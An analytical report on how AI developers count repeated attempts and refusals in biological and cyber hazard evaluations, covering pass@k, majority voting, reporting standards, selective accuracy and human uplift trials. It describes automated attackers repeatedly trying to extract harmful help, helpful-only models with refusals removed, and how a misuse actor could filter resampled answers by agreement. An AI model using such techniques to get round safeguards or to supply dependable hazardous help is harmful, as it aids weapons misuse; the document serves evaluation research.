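The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what seven developers had tested by July of that year. A companion table lists how they used repeated attempts. OpenAI reported consensus@32 for o3 on multiple-choice biology questions and pass@12 on cyber challenges. Anthropic reported pass@5 for Claude Opus 4 on long written virology tasks and pass@30 on cyber challenges.

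OpenAI's scoring choices match how the two fields differ in whether users can tell when an answer is right. The cyber challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a hidden string and knows when they have found it. Multiple-choice biology questions give no such signal, so a vote among the model's answers is closer to what an unaided user could do. The vote can still understate what an expert would get, because a model that answers a question correctly three times in ten scores zero on it if it gives the same wrong answer more often.

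Anthropic's pass@5 for virology makes more sense as a cautious upper limit, or as an estimate for someone with an expert at hand, than as a description of a novice.

The two companies' cyber scores weren't comparable either, because they used different values of k. A challenge that a model solves in 5% of independent attempts has a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%.

The institute found no mention of repeated sampling from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Users could still have sampled any of the models repeatedly. Some commercial products automatically generate several answers in parallel and return one, so a single request to them is already a kind of best-of-k sampling.

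### What the 2026 system cards disclose

The long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 describe repeated attempts in much more detail for cyber tests than for biology tests.

| Developer and test | Attempts per task | Scoring rule given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, four novice-level biology tests | Not stated | Share correct, with and without credit for refusals |
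| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 1 and 4 | Any success counts |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 5 | Progress pooled over all five |
| Anthropic, virology questions | Not stated | Mean over all trials |
| Anthropic, biological sequence design | 8 | Mean, with individual runs shown |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 5 | Mean per trial, progress over three trials, and total full exploits |
| Anthropic, Firefox 147 | 5 | Share of all trials that succeed |

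OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra at 55.78% on 322 virology questions with no partial credit. One run, or one majority vote per question, would produce a whole number of right answers, but neither 179 (55.59%) nor 180 (55.90%) matches that score. Unless OpenAI dropped some questions, the score must be an average over several runs. That would be a change from the consensus@32 it used for o3, so the two models' scores would differ partly because of the scoring method.

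ExploitBench shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It divides an attack on a browser's JavaScript engine into 16 stages and covers 41 known flaws. OpenAI combines the stages reached over five attempts and gives full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends in a complete exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under this rule. Anthropic also ran five attempts per flaw but combined the stages from only three of them, chosen at random. Separately, it reported that Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 stages per attempt (74%) and produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts (54%). Half of the 410 attempts included prompts to keep trying.

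None of those figures is comparable to OpenAI's 100%. If a model had a 54% chance of fully exploiting each flaw on any one attempt, and attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 90% of the time and at least once in five 98% of the time. Astra may well be the stronger model, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

The most informative disclosure gives both a first-attempt score and a score within several attempts on the same test, because the gap between them shows whether failures are random. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an account of the release, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had an equal and independent chance of solving every task on each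 attempt, it would have solved 96% within four. Instead, it mostly failed the same tasks each time, so a user who kept asking would have gained little.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reports a similar pair of figures. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Sol solved six of ten, with an average of 27%. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts, so the "at least once" results can't be interpreted precisely.

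OpenAI and Anthropic count attempts differently when they test safeguards than when they test dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts to extract harmful help and credits the model only if it resists all of them. This is the all-k score from the defender's side, and subtracting it from 100% gives the attacker's pass@n. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist a hundred in a row only 37% of the time. Anthropic lets its automated attacker make up to 400 calls and return to an earlier point in the conversation. These tests assume a persistent adversary. The same adversary could question a model that does answer just as persistently, and an average over single attempts doesn't reflect that repeated questioning.

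Google DeepMind publishes its results in separate safety reports, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. The cyber analysis in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from late 2025, considers how far a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. This suggests another way to handle repeated attempts, because evaluators who put a price on each attempt don't have to pick a value of k. If an attempt costs $2 and works 10% of the time, a success costs $20 on average. Irregular reported this kind of figure for Astra, putting its cost per solution at about a third of Sol's. The measure works where success is obvious, but in biology, checking an answer would usually cost more than getting it from the model.

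Developers of open-weight models have disclosed the least. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI, the first three of which release open weights. Outside researchers have since filled part of the gap. Liu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ten times on each task, alongside the leading closed models, and scored all the models by the same rule. Such comparisons are more useful than a company's own score under a rule it chose, but they cover only the tasks the researchers picked.

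### How evaluators count refusals

Models often decline to answer hazardous questions, and evaluators have to decide what a refusal is worth. If s is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share refused, the three usual scores are

Refusals as failures = s

Refusals excluded = s / (1 − r)

Refusals as successes = s + r

OpenAI reports two scores for Astra on its 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge: 63.33% with refusals counted as failures, and 90.00% with refusals and evasive answers counted as successes. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasions and six wrong answers. Excluding the 16 would give 38/44, or 86%. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, based on expert consensus, so Astra falls below it only when refusals count as failures.

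Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on the model's score, since at best it would have answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI warns that this method also distorts trends. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its adjusted scores jumped because of safety training rather than new knowledge.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, excluded refusals instead. Its results appear in the same card, so a reader comparing virology scores has to account for two ways of handling refusals and two versions of the model.

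Excluding refusals is fair only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Wang, Xu and colleagues found signs in *BioSecBench-Function* that this assumption can fail badly. They tested 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 111 tasks in interpreting biological data. In one category, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one piece of software and 58% with another, because with the first it refused tasks that it attempted and got wrong with the second.

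How refusals were counted also changed which model ranked first. Claude Opus 5 led with 50.3% when refusals were excluded, but fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%, when they counted as failures. Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts, compared with 0.6% for Grok. If refusals counted as successes, Opus 5 would pass Grok again with about 59%, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 would score about 62% with one piece of software, and half of that score would come from refusals.

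High refusal rates also leave few answers to score. Liu and colleagues exclude refusals but flag any score where the model refused at least half the time, and add a second flag at 90%. With at most ten questions and ten runs per question, a score with the second flag rests on no more than ten answers. Three leading models refused every sample of one task, so they have no score for it. The open-weight models rarely refused, so their scores are easier to interpret.

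Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained not to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for several biology scores, and OpenAI used a helpful-only version for its most severe category. This is probably the best way to estimate what someone could get from a model after defeating its safeguards. But removing refusals can also make a model less capable. On one protein-prediction test, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and its ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the cautious choice but adds another best-of-two selection to the result.

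### Judging the disclosures against a reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria, and 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a bad test can pass if the developer describes it fully.

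Under the criteria relevant to repeated attempts, a developer should describe its sampling strategy, such as best-of-N, and for full credit also give settings such as temperature. It should report suitable summary statistics, usually the mean, the maximum or both, and justify the choice. It should also report a confidence interval or similar measure, the number of runs, and how much refusals affected the results.

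A model's maximum score across runs can be much lower than its pass@k. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has an independent 30% chance of answering each correctly. Over five runs, its mean score will be about 30% and its best about 35%, but its pass@5 will be about 83%, because pass@5 counts a question as solved if any of the five attempts is right. A developer could therefore satisfy that criterion by reporting the mean and maximum without showing how well a user who can recognise right answers would do.

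The standard's example results have a similar weakness. One row gives a mean of 52.6% over five runs, and the next gives 63.7% for best-of-5. The second also gives the model more compute, so the rows don't show how much of the gain came from choosing among attempts. The standard also says that changing the sampling strategy doesn't usually count as an alternative testing condition that it wants developers to report, so they have little reason to publish pass@1, pass@k and consensus@k side by side.

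In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described how the developer drew out the model's best performance. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for this test, but it left out the human scores that the others included.

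Reed and colleagues also show that the answer format can hide progress between models. OpenAI asked for a single correct option and reported a score of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. When the test's designers required the complete set of correct statements, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

By 2026 OpenAI had switched to the harder format. It also exceeds the standard on refusals, because readers can work out the number of refusals from the two scores. But the text on its novice-level biology tests gives neither the number of runs nor any measure of uncertainty. For the 60-question test, the choice of questions alone gives the 63% score a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

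Anthropic gives 95% intervals for its virology questions, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, but doesn't say in the text how many trials they cover. For the set-up of several tests, it refers readers to earlier system cards. McCaslin and colleagues don't accept this practice because they want the evidence in one document. Anthropic discloses that it rewrote the virology test for newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter, so readers shouldn't make much of a three-point lead on this test.

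### When the scoring rule changes the verdict

In 2026, the choice of scoring rule seldom decided how a company classified its model. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests when refusals counted as successes, and on two when they counted as failures. OpenAI applies the classification as a precaution, so it would probably have reached the same conclusion either way. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly crossing its equivalent threshold.

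For higher levels of risk, the companies rely less on scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons, mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, argues that these assessments have come to depend less on formal tests and more on impressions because models keep getting top scores. Changing how attempts are counted can't fix a test that no longer distinguishes between models.

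Whether a score is an average or a best attempt matters more when it is close to a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In 2025, Anthropic reported pass@5 for tasks of this kind. The 2026 text doesn't specify whether the new scores are averages or best attempts, which could determine whether the lower score exceeds 0.80.

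Anthropic's sequence-design test is another close case. It compares the model's average score first with the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, then with the best of them. On the part of the test that involves predicting measurements, Mythos 5.1's average over eight attempts passed the first threshold but not the second, though one attempt beat the best human. Under best-of-8 scoring, the model would have passed both. Comparing an average with the top result from 57 people is a strict standard. But a real user could benefit from that one attempt only if they could pick it out from the other seven without already having the measurements.

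## Whether evaluations measure which answers a user can trust

Average scores, majority votes and pass@k all count right answers, but they don't measure how well a user could tell those answers from the wrong ones. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in this. Evaluators could often measure it with samples they already collect, but no developer appears to do so in its hazard tests, and the EU's rules don't clearly require it.

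### Two models that score 60%

Suppose Model A and Model B each answer the same 100 questions 20 times, and each model's majority vote is right on 60 of them. For both models, the 20 answers agree strongly on 50 questions and weakly on the other 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the 50 with high agreement | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the 50 with low agreement | 30% | 60% |
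| AUROC of high versus low agreement | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A user who accepts only the high-agreement answers acts on one wrong answer in ten with Model A and four in ten with Model B. If a task needs three of those answers to all be right, the user succeeds 73% of the time with Model A and 22% with Model B, assuming independent errors. Filtering Model B's answers this way discards half of them without making the rest more accurate.

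Real models can differ almost as much. The Qwen and Llama models that Bahuguna tested on GPQA differed by six points in overall accuracy and by 24 points in accuracy on the answers with high agreement.

Reporting pass@k as well wouldn't reveal the problem, because pass@k depends only on how many samples are right. The usefulness of agreement among samples depends largely on whether the wrong ones repeat a single answer, which pass@k doesn't measure.

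In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a related complaint about standard scores. They gave 18 models simple everyday questions in groups of four closely related prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and in every group they succeeded at least once in four tries. But they succeeded on all four tries in only 85.8% of groups on average. This all-four score measures how often a model makes a mistake in a group, but not whether a user would notice. A model fails whether it gives one stray answer in four or the same wrong answer every time, but only the stray answer would make a user suspicious.

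### What a selective-accuracy test would record

Selective prediction, the study of predictors that may decline to answer, already has the tools to distinguish Model A from Model B. The steps below are a proposed way to adapt those tools to hazard evaluations and are not an established procedure.

1. Choose the cut-offs on harmless questions from a neighbouring subject, then apply them unchanged to the hazard questions. Someone planning misuse can look up the answers to ordinary biology questions but usually can't check the hazardous ones, so this copies their position.
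2. Ask the model each question 20 times in separate conversations, and reorder the options each time if the question is multiple-choice. Store every answer and refusal, the model's stated confidence, and the log-probabilities if the API returns them.
3. Put the same questions to three other companies' models, five times each.
4. Take the majority vote as the model's answer and grade it.
5. Rank the questions by each signal in turn (agreement rate, match with the other models, token probability, stated confidence) and plot a risk-coverage curve for each.
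6. Report selective accuracy when the user keeps 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers, beside the accuracy on all of them.
7. Report what each signal cost per question in calls and money.

Fixing the coverage makes models comparable because the evaluator keeps the same share of questions for each. A fixed cut-off can keep very different shares. In Ding's audit, the same cut-off kept many more questions for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini with a step-by-step prompt. The evaluator should also choose the signal that works best on the harmless questions before seeing the hazard results. Choosing it afterwards would make the filter look better than it is, since one of several signals can look good by luck.

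The design requires 35 responses per question, or 3,500 for 100 questions. At an assumed five cents each, the responses cost $175, compared with $5 for asking each question once. Expert grading costs hardly increase, because the graders need to mark only one answer per question.

Finding enough questions is harder. With 50 accepted answers, a selective accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, and one of 60% has a margin of about 14, which is enough to tell Model A from Model B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95%, an evaluator would need about 430 accepted answers per model, or about 860 questions at 50% coverage. The sampling would cost roughly $1,500, which is still cheap for a large developer, but few hazard tests have that many questions. OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge for GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 60.

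The design also works only where correct answers look alike. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, includes some with many correct solutions, such as designing the short DNA strands that start a copying reaction. It grades these answers with a program that simulates the reaction. Twenty different answers could all be correct, so disagreement among them would be little evidence of error. A user with similar software could test the answers directly and wouldn't need a vote.

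### Precision and coverage on LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical research tasks and the predecessor of LABBench2, comes closest to this measurement in biology. It lets a model decline questions, so it can measure coverage, precision (also called selective accuracy) and overall accuracy, which equals coverage times precision. In LAB-Bench the model filters its own answers, while a user-built signal relies on the user to filter them.

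*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which tests a tool that finds evidence in the biology literature, reports all three scores for several models. The table averages four categories: database lookup, protocol troubleshooting, DNA and protein sequence work, and a difficult set of molecular cloning tasks. The rows with the search tool use only the public questions, which are about 80% of the total.

| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
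|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o with the search tool | 64.8% | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with the search tool | 92.7% | 58.3% | 54.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differ by only a tenth of a point in accuracy but by more than ten points in precision. The search tool did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy, but it made its answers more reliable. GPT-5.4 is 15 points more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its precision is slightly lower. It gets more right mainly because it answers more questions, and someone who acted on its answers would be wrong about as often as someone who acted on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

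These scores still give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. On the database questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 25% with a precision of 51%, and GPT-4o answered 47% with a precision of 43%. Claude may be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may just decline more readily. If GPT-4o had cut its coverage to 25% by dropping answers at random, its precision would have stayed at 43%. If it had dropped only wrong answers, its precision would have reached 79%. Finding out where GPT-4o falls in that range would require ranking its answers.

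A model can also fail to decline when it lacks the information to answer, which is when the user needs it to. *EMBL AI Librarian* includes 91 questions that require the full text of a particular paper. Without a search tool, GPT-5.4 could have declined them, but it answered all 91 and got 17.6% right. With web search, it declined a few and got 76.2% of the rest right. Repeated sampling might have exposed the guesses it made without search, if the wrong answers varied.

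Developers tend to leave out precision and coverage when they use these questions to assess hazards. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, uses LAB-Bench to test for biological knowledge and plots only accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals. LABBench2 also reports accuracy alone. Most of its questions require an open response, so wrong answers can vary more, and agreement between answers could be more informative than on the original multiple-choice test.

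### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It is one of the few prominent benchmarks with an official confidence score. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains, the evaluator asks the model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then computes the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

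RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight than expected calibration error does. With two equal bins and gaps of ten points and zero, the expected calibration error is 5% and the RMS error is 7.1%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports early results, in which the error was above 70% for most models. *HLE-Verified* (2026) gives later figures for Gemini 3 Pro on both the original exam and a version with corrected questions and answers.

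| Gemini 3 Pro | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam | 40.4% | 56% |
| Corrected exam | 48.2% | 49% |
| Revised questions only, before revision | 19.0% | 74% |
| Revised questions only, after revision | 48.9% | 45% |

Faulty questions and answer keys accounted for part of the apparent overconfidence. They would distort a selective-accuracy test in the same way, because a confident, correct answer would be scored as a confident mistake if the key was wrong.

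In every row, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 93% and 97%. This would happen if Gemini claimed about 95% confidence in nearly every answer, although other patterns could give similar totals. If Gemini did this, the calibration error provides almost no information beyond the accuracy, and the stated confidence gives a user little help in choosing between answers.

Even a good calibration score wouldn't show which answers a user can trust. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always states 0% has an error of 100%. Models A and B would also both have a calibration error of zero if they stated 60% confidence in every answer, even though agreement would separate right answers from wrong ones only for Model A.

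The organisers' choice of questions also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary ones. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the organisers automatically rejected any question that the models of the time could answer, which removed many questions on which high confidence would have been justified. The best score had reached 48.4% by February 2026, and newer models have probably passed it.

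*HLE-Verified* ran each model five times per question and averaged the results for accuracy. The same runs could also have shown how often each model repeated its answer, with no extra model calls. Five samples give only a crude estimate, but it would show whether agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does.

### Thresholds look only at accuracy

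Hazard evaluations with a published numerical threshold, such as OpenAI's for practical laboratory knowledge and Anthropic's for long virology tasks, set it on accuracy or a similar score. None seems to have a threshold on selective accuracy, precision or calibration error.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues doesn't require one either. Its checklist covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether the developer set those thresholds before running the test, but it has no item on calibration or selective accuracy. In its example, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability. A score of 60% or more is some evidence for it and calls for further testing, so Models A and B would both be tested further.

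A third model shows how an accuracy threshold could go wrong. Suppose Model C is right on 45 of its 50 high-agreement answers, like Model A, but on only ten of the other 50. It scores 55%, so the example threshold of 60% would rule the capability out. Yet a user who kept only the high-agreement answers would have half the questions answered with 90% accuracy, which is far better than Model B offers with its score of 60%. McCaslin and colleagues base their limit on the score of human novices on the same multiple-choice test, and they would surely accept a different limit if it were better justified. An evaluator could keep the 60% limit and add a second condition, such as a maximum selective accuracy at 50% coverage.

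### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The strongest argument that developers should already be testing this comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but the Act is binding. Companies that sign the code must submit a report on each model's risks, safeguards and external evaluations before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

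Under an appendix on model evaluations, companies that sign must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario they are assessing. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, including the software around it. The appendix lists test-time compute (the computation a model spends on answering), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples. It doesn't mention repeated sampling, voting or consulting several models.

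Repeated sampling probably falls under test-time compute. A novice can ask a question 20 times, so an evaluator who asks once hasn't matched what that novice can do. It is less clear whether the code also covers filtering. Its glossary defines elicitation as work to enhance a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that evaluators can measure their full range. A filter doesn't improve the model, so a company could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. A regulator could reply that the filter changes the model's effects, which the definition includes. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the text doesn't settle the question.

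Elsewhere, the code lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of systemic risk, which gives a company some reason to consider users who compare several models. But the list covers what to consider when identifying risks, and it doesn't require companies to test a panel of competitors' models.

The code is also much more specific about people who might steal a model than about people who might misuse one. Its security section defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but for elicitation it refers companies to the misuse actors in their own scenarios. A company whose scenarios assume a novice who asks each question once can therefore meet the requirement with less testing than one whose scenarios assume a patient user with three subscriptions.

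Under the code, evaluators get what they would need for a selective-accuracy test: access to logits where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for parallel runs and re-runs. The code also treats re-running tests under varied conditions as one way to show that results are sound. These re-runs are meant to make the score accurate, but they would also show how often the answers change.

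Companies' reports show how they interpreted such requirements in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's text with eight developers' disclosures and classifies repeated attempts as test-time compute or parallel attempts.

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass@5 on long virology tasks |
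| OpenAI, GPT-5 | pass@12 on cyber challenges, several runs on AI research tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tests, 50 on tests of deceptive behaviour |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None mentioned |

All these practices give the model more chances to succeed. Even OpenAI's earlier consensus@32 score for o3 counted correct votes but did not measure whether a strong majority is more trustworthy than a narrow one.

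Other guidance is just as general. A safety framework written to follow the code, hosted by the non-profit evaluator METR (2025), calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" to avoid underestimating a model, and for appropriate safety margins. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes work by an international network of such institutes on inference settings, scoring criteria and refining elicitation. An evaluator could include selective accuracy under any of this guidance, but none of it requires them to.

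### The case against adding the measure

Filtering answers adds little when a model gets nearly everything right. If a model scores 97% on 100 questions, a perfect filter would add only three points, and three wrong answers are too few to estimate how well any signal separates them from the right ones. Laurent and colleagues note that models have nearly saturated parts of LAB-Bench or exceeded human performance on them. A selective score would not be worth the effort on such tests, but it would be on harder ones. Accuracy on LABBench2 was 26 to 46 points lower than on LAB-Bench, which puts many scores back in the range where Models A and B can differ.

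The cost of repeated attempts is a serious objection for long tasks, though a weak one for short questions. Twenty attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours could cost more than the rest of an evaluation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recommends a tiered approach that reserves the most rigorous and costly safety tests for some models. A developer could take a similar approach to selective accuracy, computing it first from the samples it already has and paying for more only if the result might change a decision.

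Publishing the results could help someone misuse the model, because a risk-coverage curve for hazardous biology questions would show which signal to use and where to set the cut-off. For sensitive details in general, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. A developer could do this for the hazardous questions and publish curves for harmless ones.

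The best objection is that pass@k may already be conservative enough. If a vote over five samples is right, at least one of the samples must be right, so pass@5 can't be lower than consensus@5. Pass@5 also limits how many right answers a filter could keep. A developer that restricts a model whenever pass@5 is high will usually have accounted for users who filter by agreement.

But pass@k limits the number of right answers, not how reliable the accepted ones are. Suppose Model C, which scores 55% by majority vote, has a pass@20 of 70%. It would pass a safety test with a threshold of 80% on pass@20, even though a user could use agreement between samples to pick out half its answers, of which 90% are correct. The danger depends on what those answers cover. If they are all textbook facts, the user could have looked them up, and the filter has added little. A selective-accuracy test should therefore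 show which kinds of question pass the filter as well as how many.

Measuring which answers a user can trust would seldom change anything for the leading closed models at present, because OpenAI and Anthropic already treat GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 as past, or possibly past, their thresholds for helping novices with biological weapons. It would matter more for smaller and open-weight models that score just below a limit, because that score is part of the argument for releasing them with fewer safeguards.

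## Human trials with resampling and several models

An automated test can calculate how much a user would gain by trusting only answers that recur across samples or models, but only trials with human participants can show whether people do this, and how well. Two large trials published in February 2026 let novices question several companies' models as often as they liked. Neither had a group restricted to one model, so the results measure the combined effect of this access and can't show how much of the gain came from cross-checking.

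### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial compares how well two groups of people do the same tasks. The treatment arm can use a model and the internet, while the control arm can use only the internet. Random assignment makes it likely that the arms are otherwise alike.

The uplift a trial measures depends on how the treatment group is allowed to use AI models. Suppose people with only the internet answer 10% of questions correctly, people who may also ask one model once answer 30%, and people who may ask three models repeatedly answer 40%. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points with one query and 30 with repeated queries to three models. Someone planning misuse isn't limited to one query, so the one-query trial would understate what they could do. Measuring only accuracy would also miss any improvement in how well people can tell which answers to rely on.

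### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, the Scale AI and SecureBio team, argued that single-model trials omit how people verify information across platforms, so they let participants use many models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants, with mostly non-technical backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, either with or without models.

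The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six were sets of questions, including LAB-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test, and the other two were a set of coding tasks and a long virology exercise. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the long exercise. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web.

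Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. On the long virology exercise, the two groups of novices scored about the same (53.4% with models and 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed a model's help to find it.

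Over all the benchmarks, the odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the accuracy with models and p₀ the accuracy without them. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Apart from rounding, this matches the study's adjusted figures, which rise from about 5% to just over 17%. Applying the ends of the interval to the same 5% gives 12% and 27%.

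The adjusted accuracy of novices with models was about 3.4 times that of novices without them. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the claim, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The two measures differ more when accuracy is higher. If novices without models had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 81% with models, only 1.6 times as high.

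The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions, so they are more useful for comparing the two arms than for predicting what a novice would score. They aren't average test scores, and most of the benchmark scores for novices with models were well above 17%.

### How well the novices knew what to trust

Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Both those with models and those without were overconfident. Answers given with complete confidence scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without. At any stated confidence above 40%, participants with models scored higher, so their ratings were better calibrated.

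But participants with models also gave very high ratings much more often. For example, if they were completely confident in 50 of every 100 answers, and participants without models in 20, they would be confident and wrong on about 28, compared with 13 for those without models. People with better-calibrated confidence can therefore still act on more wrong answers if they feel sure more often.

The study reports that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify outputs and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A language model derived both figures from what participants wrote, so they aren't direct counts of behaviour. They also can't be shares of the participants, because no share of a group of 57 or fewer people rounds to 83.1%. They fit 64 and 40 out of 77, which suggests the researchers counted many people more than once, perhaps once per benchmark.

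Neither figure measures whether checking worked. Someone who feels unsure after seeing two models disagree has received a useful warning but still has to decide which answer to submit. Only 12% of responses named error detection as the most useful kind of help, well behind explaining concepts and finding information.

### Why models alone often did better

On several benchmarks, a model working alone beat the novices who had access to models.

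| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

One likely reason is that novices replaced the model's correct answers with their own wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A novice who keeps a random 70% of its answers, and gets 5% of the remaining questions right alone, would score 43.5%, close to the LAB-Bench result. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which fits this explanation.

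A confidence signal would reduce that loss but not remove it. If the novice instead rejected the 30% of answers with the lowest agreement rate, and the model was right on a quarter of those, the novice would score 54%. That is still below 60%, because the replacement answers would be right even less often. But 75% of the answers they kept would be right. The study's main results score every answer equally, so they don't show the benefit of knowing which ones to act on, but the researchers could calculate it from the confidence ratings.

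Comparing novices with the best model is also slightly unfair to them, since they didn't know in advance which model was best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices matched the average model.

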